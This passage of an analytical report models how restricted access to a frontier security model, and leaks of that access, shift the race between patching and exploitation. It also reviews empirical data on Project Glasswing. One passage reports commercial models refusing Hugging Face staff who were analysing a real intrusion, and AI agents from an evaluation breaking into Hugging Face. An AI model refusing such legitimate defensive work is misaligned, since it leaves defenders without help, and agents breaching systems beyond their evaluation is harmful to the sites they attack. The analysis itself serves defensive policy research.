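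In the model, a shipped patch reaches another 11% of machines each week and covers all of them after about nine weeks, based on an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw. An attack does harm in proportion to the share of machines still unpatched. After four weeks, 56% of machines in the model are unpatched, compared with 35% of instances in Verizon's data. But the model's patch eventually reaches every machine, while Verizon's figures level off with 9% unpatched.

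The laboratory chooses the window that gives the best result for defenders after subtracting a cost for each week of delay.

### Success rates from a panel of language models

Nobody has measured how often a hacker or a maintainer with a given model succeeds in a week, so the researchers asked five copies of GPT-5.1 to estimate the rates. Each copy played a different security expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. All five read the same evidence, including benchmark results and the developers' documentation. GPT-5.1 wasn't among the models they rated.

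The method imitates a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates independently, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, and then revise their answers. The table gives the panel's average for each step. The last two columns follow from those averages. A step with a chance *p* of success each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average, and the total for successive steps is the sum of their times.

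| Model | Find flaw | Write exploit | Diff patch | Write patch | Test patch | Exploit ready (weeks) | Patch shipped (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 4% | 6% | 9% | 12% | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| o4-mini | 12% | 7% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 17% | 12% | 15% | 22% | 28% | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 22% | 14% | 17% | 24% | 29% | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Mythos Preview | 31% | 26% | 29% | 31% | 37% | 7.1 | 10.2 |

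### What the game predicts

When both sides always have the same model, better models don't help defenders much. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while defenders' total losses barely change, from 13.79 to 13.22. (One unit is a week of attacks on a flaw that no machine has patched. The losses also include a small cost for each action the defender takes.)

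*The Oracle's Gambit* attributes this to the attacker having fewer steps than the defender. But by the panel's own rates, the attacker is faster on average only from Opus 4.5 onwards. With GPT-4o, the defender ships a patch more than four weeks before the attacker has an exploit, while with Mythos Preview the exploit is ready three weeks before the patch. The panel thought the newest model had improved most at writing exploits.

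With two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. Compared with releasing the model to everyone at once, it lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and reduces defenders' losses by 3.48. Keeping attackers on Opus 4.6 throughout would reduce them only slightly more, by 3.75, because most patches are in place by the time the 24 weeks end.

The researchers also redrew the rates at random for each step from one model to the next in the table, assuming a single flaw and using the panel's disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Some head start was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the step. The best length is much less certain. For Mythos Preview, the median was 12 weeks with one flaw, half the figure for two flaws.

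The answer also depends on how much harm delay causes, which the researchers couldn't estimate from public data. They chose a value that makes the best head start longer than zero but shorter than the full 48 weeks. The result is therefore better evidence that a head start helps than that it should last 24 weeks.

### Adding a leak

The figures below are illustrative. They use the rates in *The Oracle's Gambit* but are not results from the paper. They assume one flaw, one attacker, and a defender who starts work on the first day and ships the patch as soon as it passes its test.

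With Mythos Preview, the defender needs on average

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks

to find the flaw, write the patch, test it and ship it. An attacker with Opus 4.6 needs

1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 weeks

to find the flaw and write an exploit. If the attacker has leaked access to Mythos Preview from the first day, this falls to

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks.

The leak turns a lead of a week and a half for the defender into a lead of three weeks for the attacker.

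Luck can move individual outcomes far from the average. Even without a leak, the attacker has a 45% chance of finishing the exploit before the patch ships. If the attacker has leaked access from the first day, that chance rises to 69%, the same as if the laboratory had released the model to everyone.

Harm is a better measure because it counts what happens after the patch ships too. Without a leak, the expected harm equals 5.2 weeks of attacks on fully exposed machines. If access leaks on the first day, it is 7.7 weeks. If both sides had only Opus 4.6, it would be 7.5. A leak on the first day therefore wipes out the entire benefit of the head start. (These figures put the benefit of withholding Mythos Preview from the attacker at 2.5 weeks, close to the paper's average gain of 2.17 for a single flaw.)

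Now suppose access leaks after five weeks, about halfway through the average repair. By then the attacker has a 21% chance of having an exploit already, a 50% chance of having found the flaw without finishing the exploit, and a 29% chance of having found nothing. With Mythos Preview, finishing the exploit takes another 3.8 weeks on average, and starting from nothing takes 7.1. Allowing for attackers who finish early, the first five weeks contribute 4.7 weeks to the average, so the total is

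4.7 + 0.50 × 3.8 + 0.29 × 7.1 = 8.7 weeks.

The attacker then has a 57% chance of beating the patch, and the expected harm is 6.4 weeks, about half that of a leak on the first day.

If access leaks after 12 weeks, halfway through the 24-week window, the attacker's chance of beating the patch for this flaw rises only from 45% to 46%, because the defender has usually shipped the patch by then. But in a real programme, defenders keep finding flaws throughout. For any flaw the defenders start work on after the leak, the attacker has the full 69% chance.

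Cutting off access early also helps. The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview in April had it for at least 14 days. An attacker who has it only for the first two weeks, and then returns to Opus 4.6, needs 10.7 weeks on average instead of 11.7. The calculation assumes only one attempt a week, but someone who ran hundreds of searches in parallel could gain much more in two weeks.

### How each kind of leak changes the race

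Leaked access improves all the attacker's rates for every flaw until the developer closes the account. A leaked finding lets the attacker skip the search for only one flaw, and it can't leak until the defender has found that flaw. If an insider passes the finding on that same week, the attacker learns of the flaw as soon as either side finds it, which takes 2.2 weeks on average. The attacker then needs another 7.1 weeks to write the exploit with Opus 4.6.

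An announcement may help the attacker find the flaw. A generous assumption is that it raises the weekly chance of success from 22% to 31%, the same as with Mythos Preview. The attacker still has to write the exploit with the older model.

| What the attacker gets | Average weeks to an exploit, without diffing | Chance of beating the patch | Expected harm, with diffing (weeks of full exposure) |
|---|---|---|---|
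| Nothing | 11.7 | 45% | 5.2 |
| An announcement that improves the search | 10.4 | 52% | 5.8 |
| The finding, in the week the defender makes it | 9.3 | 60% | 6.4 |
| Access from the first day | 7.1 | 69% | 7.7 |
| Access after five weeks | 8.7 | 57% | 6.4 |
| Access after 12 weeks | 10.4 | 46% | 5.3 |

For a single flaw, a finding that leaks immediately does about as much harm as access that leaks after five weeks, but leaked access can affect many flaws. If defenders were repairing 100 such flaws and the attacker could work on all of them at once, access from the first day would add about 250 weeks of full exposure, compared with 1.2 weeks for one leaked finding. A leaked exploit would be worse than a leaked finding because the attacker could skip both steps.

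Attackers can diff a patch once it ships, so the harm in every row of the table includes harm from diffing. On average, diffing takes 5.9 weeks with Opus 4.6 and 3.4 weeks with Mythos Preview. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the share of attacks that use diffing peaks at 21% with one flaw and 54% with two. The share is higher with two flaws because the defender may ship a patch for one while the attacker is busy with the other, so there is more often a patch worth diffing. These peaks occur when machines update slowly. If at least 45% of machines installed the patch each week, diffing would hardly be worth the attacker's time.

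Of the five success rates, patch testing and patch writing have the most effect on attacks and on defenders' losses. Diffing speed has the least effect on the game's results, partly because the attacker has another route that is nearly as fast. With Mythos Preview, an attacker who has already found the flaw has a 26% chance each week of writing an exploit without the patch, and a 29% chance with it.

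The result also depends on the panel's estimate of how slow diffing is. In the single-flaw illustration without a leak, removing the diffing route lowers the expected harm only from 5.2 weeks to 5.0. If the attacker could always diff a patch within a week, the expected harm would rise to 6.1 weeks. That increase would be larger than the one the announcement causes in the table, but smaller than the one from a leak of access on the first day.

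### How far to trust the rates

In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), Lorenz and Fritz, two of the four people behind the game, tested the panel method on questions with known answers. The panels predicted an AI system's score on a security benchmark from the scores of other systems. The two most capable models they tried as panelists, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average.

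That is impressive, but a benchmark score isn't a real-world weekly success rate, which nobody can check. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the system was better than every other system the panel had seen. Mythos Preview, the strongest model on the list, is in the same position.

The panel's disagreement is also a poor measure of uncertainty. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of ransomware risks, they had models simulate experts who read each other's reasons. Afterward, estimates from different experts simulated by the same model were only 0.5 percentage points apart, while estimates from the same expert simulated by different models were still 4.4 points apart. The game's rates came from five experts all simulated by GPT-5.1, so the finding that a head start is best in at least 80% of draws is probably less certain than it sounds.

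Tests by Xiao and colleagues suggest that the panel underestimated how much Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview built eight exploits from a set of Firefox fixes, while Opus 4.6 built one from the same set. The panel had estimated that Mythos Preview was only 1.7 times as likely as Opus 4.6 to turn a patch into an exploit in a week. If the true gap is wider, both a head start and a leak of access matter more than the game's rates imply. Mythos Preview also needed only hours, which a game with weekly rounds can't represent.

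### Long queues, hidden leaks and more attackers

The game has at most three flaws because the calculation grows too quickly with each added flaw. Real programmes have thousands, and many wait a long time for repair. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models this backlog as a queue, which stays under control only if usable findings arrive more slowly, on average, than staff can fix them. Once findings arrive faster than that, better AI search makes the queue longer, and staff also get worse at picking out the urgent cases.

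A leaked finding is much more dangerous if the defender is slow to start on a patch. At the game's rates, an attacker who has the finding and Opus 4.6, but no exploit yet, has a 54% chance of finishing first if the defender starts immediately. If nobody starts on the patch for ten weeks, the chance rises to 90%. So few of the flaws Anthropic reported had been patched by November that the longer delay may be more realistic for many open-source projects.

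Both players in the game can also see exactly how far the other has got. *The Oracle's Gambit* describes this as favoring defenders, who can work first on whichever flaw the attacker is closest to exploiting. It would favor them even more if the game included leaks, because the defender would notice the attacker's sudden progress and respond. But real leaks can go unnoticed for years, as Trenchant's did.

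Assuming a single attacker errs in the other direction, by overstating the effect of a leak. If five attackers work independently with Opus 4.6, the chance that at least one has an exploit before the patch ships rises from 45% to 87%, so a leak to one of them changes less. Attackers share tools and copy each other, though, so they aren't really independent.

The number of attackers can also grow the longer a flaw stays open. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a changing population of attackers for each flaw and finds that a few flaws with unusually long delays can attract so much activity that the average number of exploits per flaw has no upper limit. An average repair time like the 10.2 weeks above is a poor guide to those flaws, which also stay in a bug database longest.

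On the other hand, the game's attacker attacks at every opportunity, at no cost and with no risk of getting caught. Real attackers would probably attack less often.

### Whom withholding delays

In the game, the attacker can't get a comparable model from anyone else before the window ends. A 24-week window starting with the Glasswing announcement on 7 April would have ended on 22 September. By then, anyone could download GLM 5.3 and use it to turn patches into exploits.

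*Who Does Withholding Delay?* starts from the problem that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A skilled criminal group or intelligence agency might steal a model, distil one, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign one. A small hospital or volunteer maintainer may have none of these options.

In the paper's illustrative example, skilled attackers need 1.05 years on average to get an adequate substitute for the restricted model, and defenders outside the programme need 1.43. After a year of restriction, 61% of the attackers would have a substitute, but only 50% of the defenders would. If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it then would add more to the defenders' abilities than to the attackers'.

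An early release may still be the wrong choice. Withholding a model delays unskilled attackers most, because they have hardly any other way to get one like it. The argument for restriction is therefore stronger if the main danger is a large number of amateurs than if it is a foreign intelligence agency. If the agency already has an equivalent model, withholding takes nothing away from it and may leave domestic defenders worse off.

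Restrictions can also hinder defenders who have access to commercial models. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands. They finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open model running on their own machines.

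In this welfare model, a defender-only window succeeds if recipients put protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the general release. If recipients do this at a rate *μ* per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate *λ*, and the window lasts *τ* years, the chance of success is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

The paper's example uses *λ* = 0.95 and *μ* = 2.5, so protection takes 4.8 months on average. For a 24-week window, the chance of success is 58%.

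*Who Does Withholding Delay?* leaves out leaks from recipients, but they are easy to include because the rates of independent routes to a substitute add together. If 50 recipients each leak access at the illustrative rate of 0.5% a month, *λ* rises by 3, and the chance of success with a 24-week window falls from 58% to 37%. A longer window would barely help, since the chance would be only 39% with no end date. If each recipient instead leaks at 0.05% a month, the chance with the 24-week window is 55%. This calculation assumes that every leak reaches a capable attacker and stays open, so it overstates the loss if the developer soon closes the account.

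The formula also assumes that attackers are equally likely to find a substitute in any month. In practice, many get one on the day a good open model comes out. The gap of four to seven months between closed and open models comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which warns that the gap doesn't predict how soon an open model will match Mythos Preview. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months. A 24-week window lasts five and a half months, so it might end just before attackers get a comparable model or some weeks after.

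The two models also give different lengths for the best window. In the welfare model's main example it is 1.72 years, almost four times the game's 24 weeks and close to the paper's two-year maximum. Across 2,048 combinations of values for 13 assumptions, the defender-only window was the best of four policies in 31% of cases. Releasing an open model with safeguards was best in 44%, and keeping access restricted in 18%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they change a lot with the range of assumptions. Restricted access is best in 8% of cases with narrow ranges and 32% with wide ones. To choose a release date, a developer would need measurements that neither model includes, above all how quickly recipients turn access into installed fixes.

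## What attackers exploited during Project Glasswing

The calculations so far use estimated success rates, but some records of real attacks are now available. After Project Glasswing began, the firms with Mythos Preview disclosed far more flaws than before, while attackers seem to have exploited about the same number.

### Thirteen firms and two comparison groups

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examines 176,384 flaws added to the CVE List, the main public catalogue of known flaws, between January 2024 and October 2026. It compares 13 "Glasswing firms" (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with firms that lacked Mythos Preview, treating IBM as having access from May and the others from April.

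The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms. None of them could join Glasswing, because Anthropic has barred firms under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025. The comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months on each side of the launch.

The second group is 26 large firms from outside China, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and five banks. Some of them may have joined Glasswing when it grew in June, so Mosk ends that comparison in May. For attacks, the comparison starts in January 2024 and covers 27 months before the launch but only two after it.

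Mosk dated the first known attack on each flaw by taking the earliest date in two catalogues of exploited flaws, CISA's and a larger one from VulnCheck. This is the day an attack became publicly known, which may be long after it began. He then checked whether that day came within 30, 60 or 90 days of the flaw's disclosure. For each period, he left out flaws that hadn't been public that long by 28 October, since recent flaws would otherwise look safer just because attackers had had less time to use them.

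### More disclosures, but a smaller share under attack

Compared with the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms increased their disclosures by about 120%, or about 36 more flaws per firm per month on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times their earlier level. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reports a similar jump. In June, notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

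Mythos Preview may not explain the whole increase, because the Chinese firms also couldn't use Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. When Mosk estimates the two effects separately, he attributes an increase of about 63% to Mythos Preview. The increase up to May was about 40% relative to the 26 other firms, which could use Anthropic's public models.

Each "before" column gives the share of the Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws that were under attack before the launch, and the next column gives the change in percentage points relative to the comparison group. The "before" figures differ because the two comparisons start at different times.

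| First known attack | Before (Chinese comparison) | Change | Before (26 other firms) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one month of disclosure | 1.4% | −0.9 | 1.6% | −0.6 (could be chance) |
| Within three months | 1.7% | −0.8 (could be chance) | 1.9% | −1.2 |
| By the day of disclosure | 1.2% | −0.8 | 1.4% | −0.9 |

With only 13 Glasswing firms, the statistics may look more precise than they are, so Mosk calls the decline suggestive.

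Attackers can exploit a smaller share of disclosed flaws without exploiting fewer flaws. Suppose software makers disclose 350 flaws a month and attackers exploit seven of them, or 2%. If a better model helps the makers disclose 700 and attackers still exploit seven, the share falls to 1%, but customers face as many exploited flaws as before. Even if attackers exploited ten, 43% more, the share would fall to 1.4%.

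Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms in Mosk's data disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months. But public exploit code, mostly demonstration code from security researchers, kept pace with disclosures. The number of Glasswing flaws with such code within three months rose by about two thirds relative to the 26 other firms.

Mosk concludes that attackers weren't using most of the added flaws. Part of the fall in the share of flaws exploited comes from how flaws are found. Many are discovered because somebody notices an attack, so they count as exploited from the start. Flaws that a company finds by scanning its own code usually haven't been used in an attack, so more scanning lowers the share even if attackers change nothing.

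Finding flaws before attackers do should eventually reduce the number of zero-day attacks, but no reduction is visible yet. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September.

### What the counts can reveal about leaks

If a finding leaks before its fix comes out and attackers use it, the flaw should later appear in this data as a zero-day, provided somebody detects the attack. The Glasswing firms had about four zero-days a month, and that number didn't change noticeably. But the margin of error (a 95% interval from Mosk's standard errors) allows for an increase of up to 84%, or about three more a month. Large numbers of attacks on leaked findings therefore look unlikely, but a few serious ones could have happened without appearing in the data.

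Mosk writes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks, which is true of all attacks within three months of disclosure. Those rose by 38% at most. But by the same calculation, attacks that began after disclosure, the kind that patch diffing makes easier, could have nearly tripled or fallen by more than three quarters. In the months after the launch, Mosk found only five Glasswing flaws that attackers first used in the 90 days after disclosure.

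The counts also treat every exploited flaw alike, whether a spy uses it against one ministry or a gang uses it against 10,000 companies. Mosk also has no data on when users installed the fixes, so attackers could have reached more machines through the same number of flaws.

For the Glasswing firms, the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that details of undisclosed flaws now have less time to leak. A software maker usually reserves the number after accepting or confirming a flaw, and publishes the entry when the fix is ready. Some of the drop may reflect a change in when firms reserve numbers, because a company that finds a flaw itself may wait until it has finished the fix. The figure also leaves out flaws that nobody has disclosed yet.

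Rediscovery, however, probably became more common. Outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch than expected, judging by researchers without that focus, and they found more in other companies' code. But newcomers more than made up for the shortfall, and outsiders' reports on Glasswing products roughly tripled, from about 18 to 54 per firm per month. These outsiders had only public models, so they could probably find some of the same flaws as the restricted model.

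### How late detection and better tools limit the result

Attacks on Chinese products take much longer to discover. For flaws disclosed before the launch, the first evidence of an attack appeared a median of 175 days after disclosure, compared with zero days for the Glasswing firms. Many of these attacks use home routers and cameras, which few security teams watch. In the main comparison, eight flaws in Chinese products had a known attack within three months, compared with 59 in Glasswing products, so one or two late discoveries could change the Chinese rate considerably.

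Attacks on the 26 other firms' products are detected about as quickly as attacks on the Glasswing firms' products, so that comparison is fairer. But the Glasswing firms' own security teams detect some of the attacks on their products, and a team busy with hundreds of new flaws might notice fewer attacks. Mosk repeated the analysis with CISA's catalogue alone, which depends less on any one company's reports, and found the same pattern.

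The study also assumes that attackers didn't have Mythos Preview, although outsiders reportedly used it from the day of the announcement. A more important problem is that attackers have since gained access to GLM 5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The count of attacks compares flaws disclosed by the end of May and follows them for three months, so it stops at the end of August and provides almost no evidence about attackers who use that model. Three months is also a short follow-up period, because some owners take that long to install a fix.

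### What a negative time to exploit means

Other statistics seem to show attackers getting much faster. *M-Trends 2026*, Google's annual review of attacks (Kutscher, 2026), estimates that the average time to exploit was −7 days in 2025. It was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

A negative number means that the attack came before the patch. Suppose attackers used ten flaws in a year, six of them 15 days before the patch and four of them 5 days after it. The average is

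(6 × (−15) + 4 × 5) / 10 = −7 days.

None of the ten attacks began exactly a week before a patch. The average is also a poor measure of patch diffing, because nobody can study a patch before it exists. The average falls if zero-days make up more of the total or if defenders take longer to notice a zero-day attack and write the patch.

The number of exploited zero-days has been fairly stable. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. When the average dropped from −1 to −7, the count rose by 12 but stayed below its 2023 level.

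The average time to exploit also leaves out nearly all disclosed flaws, because it can only be measured for flaws that attackers have used. The wider report, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), bases its metrics on the company's own investigations of targeted attacks, so it draws on attacks serious enough for somebody to call in investigators. All of this data is from before Glasswing. Kutscher writes that human and systemic failures were still behind the vast majority of successful break-ins in 2025.

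Readers can easily mistake a share of exploited flaws for a share of all flaws. For example, StackHawk (2026) cites a Google finding that attackers exploited 12% of "already-disclosed vulnerabilities" within a day of a patch. The 12% probably refers to the 41 exploited n-days that Mandiant studied for 2023, which would make it five flaws. It can't be a share of all disclosed flaws, since attackers exploit only about 1% of those within months.

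### The Zero Day Clock and CISA's dates

The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, reports an even steeper fall. Its *Methodology* gives a median of 771 days for flaws from 2018, 68 days for 2022 and zero for 2025. The data include only flaws with confirmed attacks, about 1.5% of those published, and the 2026 figure is based on 44 flaws.

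Part of this fall comes from how the website collects its data. A flaw from 2018 has had years to be attacked for the first time, and a late attack raises the median. When the website last checked its figures, on 11 May, even a flaw from 1 January 2026 had been public for only about 130 days, so slower attacks on this year's flaws can't be in the data yet. Mosk's fixed periods avoid this problem.

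The early figures are also too high, because CISA didn't start its catalogue until November 2021. If attackers used a flaw within a week in 2018 but the only recorded date is when it entered the catalogue, the delay looks like three years or more. The website fills some of these gaps with dates from a database of exploit code, but those dates record when the code was published rather than when attackers first used the flaw.

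A late CVE entry can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a company describes a flaw on 1 March, attackers use it on 5 March, and the CVE entry appears on 10 March. The Zero Day Clock would record −5 days and count the flaw as a zero-day, although the attack came four days after the flaw became public. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026), by someone who works on the competing database VulnDB, gives this as one reason the Clock counted 320 zero-days for 2024 while VulnDB counted 89. Google counted 78 for that year.

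In the website's own table, the share of exploited flaws labelled as zero-days rose from 48% in 2024 to 54% in 2025. But the number of zero-days fell from about 298 to about 261, because the total number of exploited flaws fell from 620 to 483.

Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalogue. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, and the average from 61 days to 28.5. Both figures depend on how quickly CISA confirms and lists an attack as well as how quickly attackers move.

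Rapid7 also reports that confirmed attacks on newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity rose from 71 to 146. This is stronger evidence that the problem is getting worse because it is a count, though better detection could explain some of the increase. Even so, attackers used only 0.8% of the flaws disclosed in 2025.

### Fast attacks on a few flaws

The two sets of figures are consistent because they describe different groups of flaws. Attackers move quickly on the flaws they want and, as far as anyone knows, leave the rest alone. In Mosk's data, the Glasswing firms disclosed 9,246 flaws between January 2024 and March 2026, and by late October 2026 there was evidence of attacks on 221 of them, or 2.4%. For those 221, the median time from disclosure to the first evidence of an attack was zero days.

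Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws likely to bring the highest return. A gang that can run three campaigns a month will prefer flaws that let it break into many companies' servers directly from the internet. The three flaws Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025 were of this kind, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. If AI finds another hundred flaws that are harder to reach or lead to less valuable data, the gang has no reason to change its plans.

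The added flaws may instead have been unattractive to attackers. But the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a widely used forecast, gave the Glasswing firms' flaws about the same chance of attack after the launch as before. This only weakly favours attackers' limited capacity as the explanation, because early scores depend largely on the type of flaw and whether exploit code exists.

Difficulty writing exploits doesn't seem to have held attackers back. The number of flaws with public exploit code rose by two thirds, yet the number under attack stayed about the same. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that an earlier Mandiant analysis of flaws from 2023 also found no consistent link between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks. Attackers may be limited more by the work of finding victims, avoiding detection and making money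 from break-ins.

If so, most leaked findings would do little harm, but a few would do a great deal. A gang could use a leaked flaw in a widely used internet-facing server in place of the flaw it had planned to use next. Mosk's count of exploited flaws would then stay the same, even if the leaked flaw let the gang into many more companies.

AI could also let attackers exploit more flaws. An attacker who automates the whole process, from reading a patch to launching the exploit, can go after flaws that wouldn't have been worth a person's time. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery of the exploit may have prevented this.

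Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream watched an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public, then aim it at government customers. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, warned in July that owners of widely used internet-facing products have less and less time to wait for a confirmed attack before acting. A low average risk offers them little reassurance, because attackers are already using a flaw by the time it appears in CISA's catalogue.

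### The first known attacks on a Glasswing finding

The security company Horizon3 used Mythos, a restricted model, through Project Glasswing to find a flaw in Rejetto HFS, a program for sharing files over the web. The program created its login keys from predictable random numbers, so an outsider could work out the key and take over as administrator. The entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61500* (2026), gives the publication date as 13 July. On 5 October, Paganini's *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (2026) reported attacks on the flaw.

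The attacks came to light 84 days after publication, which is slow compared with the averages above. This looks like an ordinary n-day, with no sign that anyone leaked the finding. Owners who had installed version 3.2.1, which doesn't have the flaw, were safe.

The dates in this case also depend heavily on the source. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-61500* (2026) still listed the flaw as not known to be exploited on 26 November, seven weeks after the news report. On 4 December, Horizon3's *Proactive Security Virtual Summit* page described it as the first publicly known Glasswing flaw in CISA's catalogue. If CISA listed it around that time, a study using only the catalogue would put the first attack more than 140 days after disclosure, outside all of Mosk's periods.

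Mosk's count of attacks on Glasswing firms wouldn't include this flaw in any case, because Rejetto isn't one of the 13. Recipients also search for flaws in other people's software, and attackers could be exploiting more of those flaws without changing the figures for Microsoft or Google.

Nobody can count such attacks reliably, because public vulnerability entries seldom mention the model that found the flaw. In April a VulnCheck researcher found 75 CVE entries that mentioned Anthropic. Of those, only 40 credited its researchers and only one named Glasswing, according to a summary on daily.dev. Attackers may already have exploited other flaws that restricted models found, without anyone connecting the attacks to the models.
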